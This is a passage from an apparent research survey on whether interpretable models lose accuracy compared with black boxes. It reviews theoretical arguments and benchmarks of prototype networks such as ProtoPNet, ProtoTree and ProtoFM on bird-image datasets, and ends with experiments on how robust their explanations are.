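Such a linear layer can separately reduce accuracy, as an example from Debot and Marra shows. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer completely, but a rule that adds up weighted concepts and applies a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right. A small decision tree, which is also interpretable, would get all four right, so this loss comes from the linear layer and not from interpretability itself.

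Rudin would probably say something similar about the four species, that the bound is an objection to one list of concepts, and that a designer who sees that the model confuses A and B can add the missing concept. Adding bill length does raise the maximum accuracy to 100%. But someone has to notice the difference, name it and label it in thousands of pictures, and in some fields nobody knows which visible differences matter.

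### When a restriction helps

Other writers base the strong view on the range of functions that a model can represent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a "fundamental" loss of expressivity in interpretable models, where one model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. According to *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), linear classifiers, rule lists and reasonably small trees are interpretable only because they cannot express complicated relations. In contrast, Barbiero and colleagues claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a model can be fully expressive and also meet their conditions for interpretability.

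Even if requiring interpretability makes models less expressive, it need not make them less accurate. A model that could represent the right function may still learn the wrong one from a small dataset. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses this possibility without defining interpretability. It assumes that someone has judged each model in a class *H* to be interpretable or not, and calls the set of interpretable ones *H*ᵢ. If *H* contains all decision trees, for example, *H*ᵢ might contain the trees with at most seven leaves. A learner then picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. The paper examines how the learner's error on new data changes when it has to pick from *H*ᵢ instead of *H*.

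That error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which more data cannot reduce. The estimation error is the extra error that results when the training sample leads the learner to pick a different model. Every model in *H*ᵢ is also in *H*, so restricting the class can raise the approximation error but cannot lower it. The estimation error usually falls, because a smaller class gives the learner fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. A standard bound on it grows with √(*C*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training examples and *C* is the capacity of the class, roughly the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

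The balance between the two depends on how much data there is, as these invented figures show.

| Approximation error + estimation error | Black box | Interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 5% + 8% = 13% | 7% + 3% = 10% |
| Much data | 5% + 0.5% = 5.5% | 7% + 0.2% = 7.2% |

The restriction improves accuracy by three points with little data but lowers it by 1.7 points with much data. If both estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*m*, the two models tie at an error of 8.2% when the dataset is 6.25 times its original size, and the black box is more accurate on anything larger. If the best interpretable model also had an approximation error of 5%, it would be much more accurate than the black box with little data and about equally accurate with much. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the Rashomon theory of Semenova and Rudin describes this second case, and that studies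 which find a trade-off need not contradict studies which find none.

They add that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to *C*/*m*, which is much faster than √(*C*/*m*). For a black box with a capacity of 100 and 10,000 training examples, the slow rate gives √(100/10,000) = 10% and the fast rate gives 100/10,000 = 1%, ignoring constants. An interpretable class with a quarter of the capacity, whose best model does make errors, stays on the slow rate at √(25/10,000) = 5%, so its bound is worse than the black box's even though the class is smaller. If a photograph fully determines the species, as Rudin's description of computer vision implies, a nearly perfect classifier exists, and the black box may get the fast rate. Restricting the class to interpretable models would then be least likely to help on the kind of problem that most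 of the models in this report address.

The analysis requires the interpretable models to be a subset of the black boxes, which may not hold for deep networks. ProtoPNet adds a prototype layer that an ordinary classifier lacks, so it may represent some functions that the ordinary classifier cannot. Concept models also train on labels that a standard black box does not use. Koh and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, a model trained through concepts has a lower excess error than a standard one when the concepts are few compared with the inputs and much less noisy than the outcome. Part of that advantage comes from the extra labels, so a comparison with a black box trained without them does not give both models the same data.

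Restricting the class can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues use the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "red crown and barred wing, or white belly and long bill, or black back and short tail". Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can reliably learn such rules in a time that grows only moderately with the number of attributes *n*. Learning becomes feasible if the algorithm may instead express the same rule as a list of conditions, each of the form "*u* or *v* or *w*", all of which must hold. But there are (2*n*)³ possible conditions, or about 11 million for 112 attributes, so the list may be too long for anyone to read. The two versions make identical predictions, so in this example interpretability requires more computing time but does not reduce accuracy.

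Rudin would have little reason to reject any of these results. She would expect the gap in approximation error to be close to zero for noisy tabular data, so that is the favourable case. Her main objection would probably be the one she made to DARPA's chart, that the analysis holds the dataset fixed. The analysis also requires that interpretability be judged independently of the training data, and Dziugaite and colleagues list model classes that depend on the training sample as an open problem.

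### A price on some cases only

A single accuracy figure can hide where interpretability reduces accuracy. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* belongs to work on hybrid models, in which a simple model handles the easy inputs and passes the hard ones to a black box. Passing on more inputs makes the hybrid more accurate but less interpretable.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) reports such a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules settled 93.5% of the test cases, and the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost, a black box made of boosted trees. The rules did essentially as well as XGBoost in the cases the system certified as more certain, and most of the additional errors came from the less certain ones. The result supports Rudin for the clear cases and her critics for a minority of difficult ones. The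 remaining gap counts somewhat against Rudin, because the data about organs were structured and she expects interpretable models to do well on such data. She could answer that better rules may exist.

### Crook and colleagues: time as a third quantity

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) wrote *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* for requirements engineers, who specify what a software system has to do. In their version of the trade-off, there are some real-world tasks for which increasing a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. This is formally compatible with much of what Rudin says, since she allows for exceptions. They and Rudin disagree about how common such tasks are.

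They think that she underestimates "hidden patterns", their term for complicated non-linear combinations of inputs that help prediction. They point out that researchers spent decades writing features for images and language by hand, with inadequate results until deep networks learned their own features from large datasets. People recognise objects effortlessly but cannot explain how in terms of pixels. Crook and colleagues argue that if simple models could exploit the same patterns, someone should have managed it in all that time. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often do not overfit even when they have more parameters than training examples. If that is right, the black box's 8% estimation error in the invented example above is too high for modern networks, and an interpretable model has less to gain from being small.

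They also have three objections to the Rashomon argument. They find no rigorous justification for assuming that there are usually many good models, or that a large set of them contains a simple one. They add that a decision tree stops being interpretable if it grows large enough. And even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long, because finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case.

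They therefore add development time to the trade-off. For a given amount of time, more performance means less explainability on some tasks, but a team with more time may find a model that is better in both respects. They want black boxes to be given the same time, so that a team that spends six months designing features for an interpretable model is compared with one that spends six months working out how its black box functions. They think the second team could achieve more than Rudin assumes, since some explanation methods pass tests of faithfulness. They cite a test by Adebayo and colleagues that Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed.

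Crook and colleagues then treat the choice as minimising cost over time, where the cost falls as performance and explainability improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing system costs 10 units a month until it is replaced. A black box takes one month to build and then costs 4 a month, while an interpretable model takes six months and then costs 3. After a year, the total cost is 10 + 11 × 4 = 54 for the black box and 60 + 6 × 3 = 78 for the interpretable model. The totals are equal after three years, at 150 each, and from then on the interpretable model has the lower total. The weights given to performance and explainability reflect the risks, so a court might give explainability more weight than a hospital does.

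Rudin answers several of these points. The theorems and experiments by Semenova and colleagues supply part of the missing justification, although only for trees, linear models and polynomials. Rudin says that current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, one such algorithm, needed up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree methods. Both can be true, since a hundred times a fraction of a second is still under two minutes. Understanding a field well enough to design good features is probably a greater burden than computing time.

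Her best answer on images would be ProtoPNet. Crook and colleagues describe interpretable models as rules, trees and linear classifiers that use features people designed. A prototype network learns its features as a black box does, so the failure of handwritten features is not evidence against it. But this also leaves the patterns hidden in the backbone, so a person can see which patch the network matched but not how it computed the similarity.

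The revised trade-off is sensible advice for a project manager, but it is hard to refute. If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, a defender of Rudin can say that the team needed more time. If it is as accurate, her critics can say that it took more time than a black box would have. Testing the revised trade-off requires fixing the budget in advance, and Crook and colleagues report no experiment that does this.

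### Grote and Buchholz: does the choice need moral values?

Many philosophers hold that only a moral judgement can settle a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. They rely on the argument from inductive risk, according to which the evidence needed to accept a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A less accurate medical model may delay some diagnoses, while a more opaque one may prevent doctors from noticing its mistakes, so choosing between them requires deciding which harm is worse.

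Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that considerations about knowledge are sometimes enough. They say that a trade-off exists only if it is impossible to satisfy both aims at once and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respects. If either condition fails, there is no moral dilemma to resolve.

They also say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas a theorem shows that two common measures of algorithmic fairness are incompatible. A similar theorem about interpretability would be hard to formulate because the concept is vague and depends on context. They assume for the sake of argument that the trade-off exists, and list Dziugaite and colleagues among those who take it for granted. That is unfair to Dziugaite and colleagues, whose analysis spends several pages on cases without a trade-off. The four-species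 bound is a kind of proof that the trade-off exists, but it covers only models restricted to a given list of concepts.

Following Rudin, they argue that the impossibility condition fails where the data are structured and the features meaningful, and they use her example of predicting reoffending. They argue that the condition that the choice be hard fails where one aim clearly matters more, as with AlphaFold, a deep learning system that predicts protein structures. Its predictions serve as hypotheses that researchers check by experiment, and since nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold, prediction takes priority for now. They add that simpler models might later reproduce an opaque model's results, but that nobody has yet tried this with AlphaFold.

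This shows how to choose between accuracy and interpretability, but not that the choice involves no loss. Scientists who choose AlphaFold for its accuracy still give up interpretability, whether or not they mind.

Medical images are harder for Grote and Buchholz's argument, because doctors want both accuracy and interpretability. They suggest prototype networks as a compromise and cite one for breast lesions whose accuracy "comes close to the state of the art". If the network is slightly less accurate, someone has to decide how many additional errors its explanations are worth, which is the moral question Grote and Buchholz hoped to avoid. They acknowledge that this solution also changes what "interpretable" means, from a simple model to a deep network with built-in knowledge of the field.

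Grote and Buchholz also consider whether interpretability is worth having at all. In some experiments, people who used simple models could follow the predictions better but did not make better decisions. If that result held generally, there would be no reason to give up any accuracy for interpretability. Grote and Buchholz think it is too early to say, because the participants were mostly online workers or students who had never used the models before.

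Rudin would presumably agree with the point about structured data, which is largely her own. She could also accept AlphaFold, since she and her colleagues exempt tasks where nobody needs a reason for the decision. She would object to assuming that the trade-off exists and then looking for ways around it, because she puts the burden of proof on those who want to use a black box for an important decision.

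### Which observations would separate the views

If an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box once the baseline is matched, interpretability did not cause the original gap. If a gap remains, the strong view gains some support, but Rudin can still say that another interpretable design would close it. Repeated failures by well-funded teams would make that reply less convincing. A single success would refute the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, at least for that task and the measure of interpretability that the team used.

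Training both models on increasing amounts of data would test the account by Dziugaite and colleagues. If an interpretable model is more accurate only because it overfits less, they would expect it to lose its lead as the dataset grows, as in the invented table. If it keeps its lead on very large datasets, something else must explain it, perhaps the additional concept labels or a poorly trained black box. CUB is too small for this test, and an advantage measured on it may not carry over to larger datasets.

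For concept models, the most informative change is a richer set of concepts. If missing concepts cause the gap, adding the right ones should narrow it, while adding more photographs with the old list should not. But a longer list can raise accuracy merely by passing more numbers to the classifier, even if the concepts are meaningless. *VLG-CBM* (2024) bounds the expected squared error when a linear classifier restricted to *k* concepts imitates one that uses all *d* features of the backbone. The bound is proportional to 1 − *k*/*d*, so with 512 features, 112 concepts leave 78% of the original bound, 256 leave half, and 512 leave nothing. The concepts in this theorem are random combinations of features with no human meaning. A fair test would therefore also train a model with the same number of random concepts and check that the named ones do better.

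## How accurate prototype networks are against a fair baseline

Prototype networks supply much of the evidence that a deep image classifier can be interpretable and still be as accurate as a black box. Rudin's example for images is ProtoPNet, and several later designs have higher reported accuracies on CUB. Published accuracies range from about 70% to 87%, but the models differ in backbone, pretraining and cropping, and any of these can change accuracy by more than the prototypes do.

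### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet compares each prototype with all 49 positions of the 7-by-7 feature grid. Two small layers after the backbone first bring every feature to a value between 0 and 1. To compare a prototype with a position, the network subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the squared distance *d*, which the network converts into a similarity score:

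similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + *ε*)).

The tiny constant *ε* keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype are identical.

This example uses three numbers instead of 128 or more. If the prototype is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and a patch is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the differences are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so *d* = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. With *ε* = 0.0001, the similarity is log(1.02/0.0201), or about 3.93. A patch at (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) has *d* = 0.32 and scores 1.42. A perfect match would score 9.2, and a patch at *d* = 1 would score 0.7.

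These invented numbers are close to those in a real case. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 3.954 to the stored head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 to the stored head of a Brewer's sparrow. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The network keeps only the highest of each prototype's 49 similarity scores. This step, called max-pooling, records how strongly a part appears but discards its location. If a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 in the final linear layer and all the others have a weight of 0, the species' total is the sum of its ten prototypes' highest similarity scores.

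### Training in three stages

In the first stage, the weights of the final layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to minimise

classification loss + *λ*₁ × cluster cost + *λ*₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training photographs. The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign so that training increases the distance. If the sparrow above were a training photograph, and those two heads were the nearest prototypes, it would contribute 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. These two terms restrict ProtoPNet to arrangements in which the features gather around prototypes,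 whereas a black box may arrange its features in any way that separates the species. If interpretability reduces ProtoPNet's accuracy, this restriction could be one cause.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers that corresponds to no picture. Projection can reduce accuracy because it changes values that were optimized during training. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest species scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a gap of at least about 14 points, so the theorem covers only confident predictions.

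The last stage retrains only the final layer and penalizes the weights that connect each prototype to species other than its own. The penalty is meant to keep the model from assigning a bird to one species because it does not resemble another. Chen and colleagues report that this stage also improves accuracy.

### ProtoPNet and its black boxes

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with a nearly matched baseline, a black box trained on each of the same six backbones with the same ImageNet pretraining and cropped photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate on the two VGG backbones, the oldest of the three designs, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points. It was less accurate on the two ResNets, by 3.1 and 3.5 points, and on the two DenseNets, by 0.3 and 2.1 points. Repeated runs varied by only a few tenths of a point, so most of these differences are real. Across all six backbones, the best black box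 reached 82.3% accuracy and the best ProtoPNet reached 80.2%.

They also combined three ProtoPNets by adding their scores, which raised accuracy to 84.8%, and they describe this as on par with some of the best deep models from other groups. But they don't report the accuracy of three of their own black boxes combined, which would probably also be higher than that of one. The combined ProtoPNet also has 30 prototypes for each species instead of ten.

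ProtoPNet falls further behind black boxes on full photographs. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), which introduced a later design, gives results for the original ProtoPNet and for black boxes on uncropped pictures. On the same two ResNets and two DenseNets, ProtoPNet's accuracy is 3.6 to 4.9 points lower. Cropping removes irrelevant background for both kinds of model, but on these backbones it helps ProtoPNet more. Chen and colleagues' figure of "at most 3.5%" for the loss of accuracy therefore holds only for cropped birds.

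### ProtoTree and its ensemble of five

ProtoTree, introduced by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaces the long sum of similarities with a binary tree of prototypes. At each fork, the network finds the patch nearest to that fork's prototype and sends the photograph to the right with a weight of exp(−√*d*) and to the left with the remaining weight. The patch with *d* = 0.02 in the example above would send the photograph right with a weight of exp(−0.14), or 0.87. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities across the leaves, with each leaf counted by the weight that reaches it.

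A person can read the tree by following only the most heavily weighted path, which gives the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of test photographs. For one scarlet tanager, the path records a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye.

The tree's explanations are much shorter than ProtoPNet's, because a prediction from a tree of height nine depends on at most nine prototypes. The tree starts with 511 prototypes, and pruning the leaves that favour no species reduces this to about 202 without changing its accuracy of 82.2%. But a tree of height seven, which has only 128 leaves for 200 species, is 41.8% accurate.

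Nauta and colleagues conclude that their work "questions the existence of an accuracy-interpretability trade-off". The evidence for this is an ensemble of five trees, which reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 85.8% to 87.5% for the black boxes they list. The ensemble has 1,008 prototypes, and explaining one prediction can take 45 of them. A single tree was five points less accurate, below all the black boxes, but its explanations are a fifth as long, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and size. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the five trees reached 91.5%, compared with 93.6% to 93.8% for the black boxes.

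None of these black boxes is a matched baseline, because Nauta and colleagues took the figures from other groups' papers. Their own backbone was a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and they cropped extra training pictures using CUB's bounding boxes. The comparison with ProtoPNet is also unmatched, because the 79.2% they quote comes from a smaller ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. *Deformable ProtoPNet* reports 81.1% for ProtoPNet on a ResNet-50, which would reduce ProtoTree's lead from three points to about one.

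### From distances to angles

*Deformable ProtoPNet* made two main changes to the original design. It divided each prototype into four or nine parts that can shift to follow a bird's pose, and it compared lists of numbers by the angle between them instead of the distance. Proportional lists have a cosine similarity of 1, whatever their size. The lists (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.8) therefore match perfectly, although their squared distance is 0.81 and ProtoPNet would score them only 0.8.

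With four-part prototypes, the new model was more accurate than the black box on all seven backbones tested. On the six with ImageNet pretraining, it led by nearly five points for the VGG networks and by 0.4 to 1.2 points for the ResNets and DenseNets. The smaller leads are fragile, since with nine-part prototypes the model was less accurate than the black box on three backbones. Among the older designs, this is still the best evidence for parity with black boxes, because the gap of up to 4.9 points on full photographs disappeared.

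The prototype model's largest lead, 86.4% to the black box's 78.7% on ResNet-50, probably comes from an unfair comparison. The prototype model's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a dataset of wildlife photos, but it is not clear that the black box's was. The other results suggest that it was not. The black box's accuracy on ResNet-50 falls between its accuracy on ResNet-34 (76.0%) and ResNet-152 (79.2%), about where an ImageNet-pretrained network of intermediate size should be. The prototype model, however, is about seven points more accurate on ResNet-50 than on the much deeper ResNet-152, most likely because of the iNaturalist pretraining.

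### How much of the progress was tuning

Rudin's warning that authors tune their own method more carefully than its competitors also applies to prototype networks, which have many settings, such as the number of prototypes and the weights of the cluster and separation losses. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much of the reported progress came from such tuning. Rudin is a co-author, so the study is partly a check on her own group's work.

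The researchers built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, and trained three versions of the model in it: the original with distances, the original with cosine similarity, and one with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes. They chose the settings using Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Each search could use up to 12 days of GPU time. The researchers set aside a tenth of the training photographs to compare settings, so that they did not have to use the test photographs to choose between them.

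On ResNet-50, the original design with cosine similarity reached 86.4% accuracy. This matches the figure that *Deformable ProtoPNet* reports and is 5.3 points above the retrained ProtoPNet. Deformable prototypes brought no clear improvement, so the 5.3-point gain did not require them.

Most of the progress seems to have come from switching from distance to cosine similarity, a one-line change to the similarity formula, and less from tuning. On all six backbones, a model with cosine similarity and the search's initial settings was more accurate than the best distance-based model the search found. Willard and colleagues plot these results without tabulating them, so we don't know exactly how many points each change contributed.

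The researchers claim a new record for prototype models in their abstract, based on an accuracy of 87.0%. They disclose that they chose the model that did best on the test photographs, and say the result is comparable with those of earlier papers that had no separate validation set. Choosing among many models this way favours ones that scored well by luck. The best model chosen on the validation photographs only ties the old record.

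The comparison with black boxes is weaker than the comparison among prototype models. Willard and colleagues list the same black-box accuracies as *Deformable ProtoPNet* and describe no tuning of black boxes. Their main accuracy table also swaps the VGG and DenseNet headings, as their other results show. Once corrected, the table has the tuned prototype models beating the black boxes by about three points on the VGG networks and 0.7 on DenseNet-161, but losing by 1.6 on ResNet-34 and 2.7 on DenseNet-121. The prototype models had slightly less training data because of the validation set, which may account for part of the deficit. Still, the results were mixed even though days of tuning for the prototype models and none for the black boxes should have favoured the prototype models.

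An appendix to *This Looks Better than That* repeats the experiment on photographs of dog breeds. The model built on ResNet-50 reached 66.8% accuracy, while the one built on DenseNet-161 reached 85.4%. On birds, the same ResNet-50 backbone had been the best by more than five points. Both experiments used the same kind of prototype layer, so the advantage on birds came largely from the backbone and its pretraining.

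Willard and colleagues then repeated the search to maximize the product of accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages three measures: whether the model uses few prototypes, whether each prototype responds to the same body part in different pictures, and whether it still does so when the picture has random noise. For prototypes that cover one grid position, the first measure is the number of species divided by the number of prototypes. It is 0.1 for a model with 2,000 prototypes and 0.79 for one of the new models, which has 253.

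For ordinary prototypes, the search raised the prototype score by 13 to 14 points on each of three backbones and lowered accuracy by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 points. The paper describes this as "without sacrificing accuracy", which is a slight overstatement. With deformable prototypes, the score rose on all three backbones and accuracy rose on two, compared with the model tuned for accuracy alone. These results suggest that accuracy changes fairly little as interpretability increases over this range, at least for these three measures of interpretability.

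### PIP-Net and ProtoViT

Nauta also led the work on PIP-Net, which is designed to give very short explanations. Its training uses two altered copies of each photograph and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic et al., 2025) lists its accuracy on CUB as 84.3%, with 495 prototypes in total and only four in a typical prediction. PIP-Net is therefore more accurate than ProtoPNet and uses fewer prototypes. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, PIP-Net reached 92%, compared with 96.2% for a black box. The black box used a newer and much stronger backbone, so the gap does not show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes.

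In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) add prototypes to a vision transformer, a newer type of backbone that divides a picture into small squares and lets information pass between all of them. Their model, ProtoViT, builds each prototype from several smaller parts. It pairs the part and the square that match best, sets both aside and repeats this among nearby squares. A learned switch can turn off unneeded parts. The network adds the remaining cosine similarities and rescales the sum. If three of four parts remain and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

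Before any of this, the network subtracts a summary of the whole picture from the features of each square. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially without this step. It probably makes the explanation less local than it looks, since a square's score also depends on the rest of the picture.

The ProtoViT abstract claims higher performance than existing prototype models, but not parity with black boxes. Turbé and colleagues list ProtoViT at 85.8% accuracy on CUB with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, they found that an average of 504 prototypes contributed to each ProtoViT prediction, so a display of the top three or four can leave out most of the reasons for the answer. They also report that the prototypes displayed by models of this kind often account for less than half of the final score, and they propose printing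 that share next to every explanation.

### Prototypes on a frozen foundation model

Recent work often uses a foundation model as the backbone, a large network trained on a vast collection of images for use in many tasks. *Tell me why* introduces ProtoFM, which adds prototypes to one such model, DINOv2. The backbone is frozen, so training changes only a small network on top, with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers. This small network compares each patch with the prototypes by cosine similarity, averages each prototype's strongest matches, and adds up these averages using weights that cannot be negative.

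When the backbone is frozen, a fair black-box baseline is an ordinary linear classifier on the same features, since neither model can gain an advantage by retraining the backbone. Turbé and colleagues took the accuracies of such classifiers from the original DINOv2 paper. ProtoFM scored 86.3% on the bird dataset CUB, where the black box scored 89.6%, and 95.1% on Pets, where it scored 96.2%. On Stanford Cars, ProtoFM did better, with 92.4% against 88.2%. It made about a third more mistakes than the black box on birds and about a third fewer on cars. With a backbone specialised for chest x-rays, ProtoFM reached an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia, and a linear classifier reached 0.884.

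ProtoFM beats the black box on cars, but this does not show that the prototypes are the reason. ProtoFM transforms the frozen features before it compares them with prototypes, while the black box trains only one linear layer. A black box with an equally large trainable part might do better on cars, and perhaps on birds, where it is already ahead. ProtoFM also uses a slightly different backbone, a later variant of DINOv2.

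ProtoFM's explanations are small, using about six prototypes for each prediction and 74 in total for all 200 bird species. On FunnyBirds, where the exact position of every body part is known, it had the highest average explanation score of the four prototype models that Turbé and colleagues tested, at 0.92. ProtoViT scored 0.86, ST-ProtoPNet 0.77 and PIP-Net 0.64. The two models with the lowest explanation scores were the most accurate, at 99% and 100%, while ProtoFM reached 96%. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off, but these results don't show that more accurate models give better explanations.

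Ma and colleagues would probably not accept ProtoFM as inherently interpretable. It skips projection, so its prototypes are not patches of training photographs, and users see the patches that best match each prototype. Ma and colleagues object to earlier models of this kind because the closest patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype, so it may not show what the model compares images with. They add that ProtoPFormer, one of these models, skips projection because it reduced accuracy. Turbé and colleagues respond that ProtoFM's training pulls patches close to prototypes, and that people also form concepts that match no single example. The point about human concepts does not answer the objection, which is about what the model computes. Turbé and colleagues could answer it by reporting the distances between prototypes and the displayed patches, or by measuring ProtoFM's accuracy after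 projection.

### Which comparisons show parity

The table lists the main accuracies on CUB. The figures for PIP-Net and ProtoViT come from Turbé and colleagues, who list them without specifying the backbone or cropping. "Missing" means that the comparison has no black-box model tested under the same conditions.

| Model | Backbone and pretraining | Photographs | Single or ensemble | Accuracy | Black box, same conditions |
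|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34, ImageNet | Cropped | Single | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Cropped | Single | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| ProtoPNet | Three backbones, ImageNet | Cropped | Ensemble of 3 | 84.8% | Missing |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | DenseNet-161, ImageNet | Full | Single | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Crops added in training, full in testing | Single | 82.2% | Missing |
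| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Crops added in training, full in testing | Ensemble of 5 | 87.2% | Missing |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161, ImageNet | Full | Single | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Full | Single | 86.4% | 78.7%, pretraining unclear |
| PIP-Net | Not listed | Not listed | Single | 84.3% | Missing |
| ProtoPNeXt | DenseNet-161, ImageNet | Full | Single | 80.7% | 80.0%, no tuning described |
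| ProtoPNeXt | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Full | Single | 86.4% | 78.7%, pretraining unclear |
| ProtoViT | Vision transformer, pretraining not listed | Not listed | Single | 85.8% | Missing |
| ProtoFM | DINOv2, frozen | Not stated | Single | 86.3% | 89.6% |

The main evidence that prototype networks match black boxes in accuracy comes from Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoPNeXt with ImageNet backbones. In these comparisons, prototype models that use cosine similarity are sometimes slightly more accurate than a black box and sometimes slightly less. ProtoPNet also comes close with a DenseNet-121 backbone on cropped bird images. The results for ProtoTree, PIP-Net and ProtoViT show progress over earlier prototype models, but they provide little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable.

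Prototype models match the black box on older backbones but may not on better ones. Those with cosine similarity lead it by three to five points on the VGG networks, roughly tie with it on ResNets and DenseNets, and trail it by 3.3 points on DINOv2. The prototype layer may mostly supply something that weak backbones lack, which would explain this pattern. But the figures come from different papers and training methods, and ProtoFM's lead on cars does not fit the pattern. On CUB, the black box on DINOv2 is more accurate than every prototype model in the table, including the ensembles.

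The most useful missing figure is the CUB accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on the iNaturalist ResNet-50, with full photographs and the same 12-day search for settings that ProtoPNeXt had. This figure would be easy to obtain. An accuracy of about 86% would mean that the best-known results for prototype networks on CUB match the baseline, while 89% would mean that they fall about three points short, a loss similar to ProtoFM's.

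## Whether people can understand and rely on prototypes

Matching a patch of a new photograph to a stored patch explains something only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and the highlighted patch is what the score depends on. ProtoPNet's design guarantees neither, because it compares lists of numbers from a backbone that is as opaque as any black box.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) strengthen the first condition: a ProtoPNet must score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They reason that when someone says "this head looks like that head", the listener learns something only if both of them find heads alike for the same reasons. Otherwise the listener would have to make sense of the network's feature lists, which nobody can read. Requiring this agreement for every pair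 of patches is too strict, because even two birdwatchers would sometimes disagree. The practical questions are how often the network's scores differ from human judgments of similarity and whether a user would notice.

### Altered photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB and picked test photographs that the networks classified correctly, in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head of the bird in the photograph. They then added noise too faint for a person to see. The network still named the right species, but it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score than before. In a random sample of 200 correctly classified photographs, they could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with a ResNet-34.

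The result is not very surprising, because noise of this kind does not occur by accident and ordinary classifiers have a similar weakness. The explanation also remained faithful in a narrow sense, since the network did find its best match on the stomach, but the match no longer meant what a person would take it to mean.

Their other experiment is more worrying because it involves no attacker. They compressed all photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEGs and left the other 100 species alone. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice. The ResNet-34 model was 82.1% accurate on test photographs prepared in the same way but only 46.1% accurate on the uncompressed originals. It had evidently learned to use the artefacts, which reveal whether a bird belongs to the compressed half of the species. The prototypes still showed parts of birds, and users could not tell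 from them that compression mattered. A hospital that collects scans from two machines could have the same problem, and a doctor would find it harder to spot than a birdwatcher would.

In this experiment, the network that relied on artefacts was 2.5 points more accurate on its own test set than the same design trained on normal photographs, which reached 79.6%.

One method of making the explanations more robust greatly reduced accuracy, while another changed it only slightly. Training on deliberately perturbed photographs cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach trick to 34% and 27% on the two backbones, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% on one and from 79.6% to 58.8% on the other. Compressing randomly chosen photographs of all species during training made the prototype scores much less erratic but did not eliminate the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76.3% with ResNet-18,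 slightly above the ordinary model, and 77.7% with ResNet-34, about two points below it.

### Birds explained by cars

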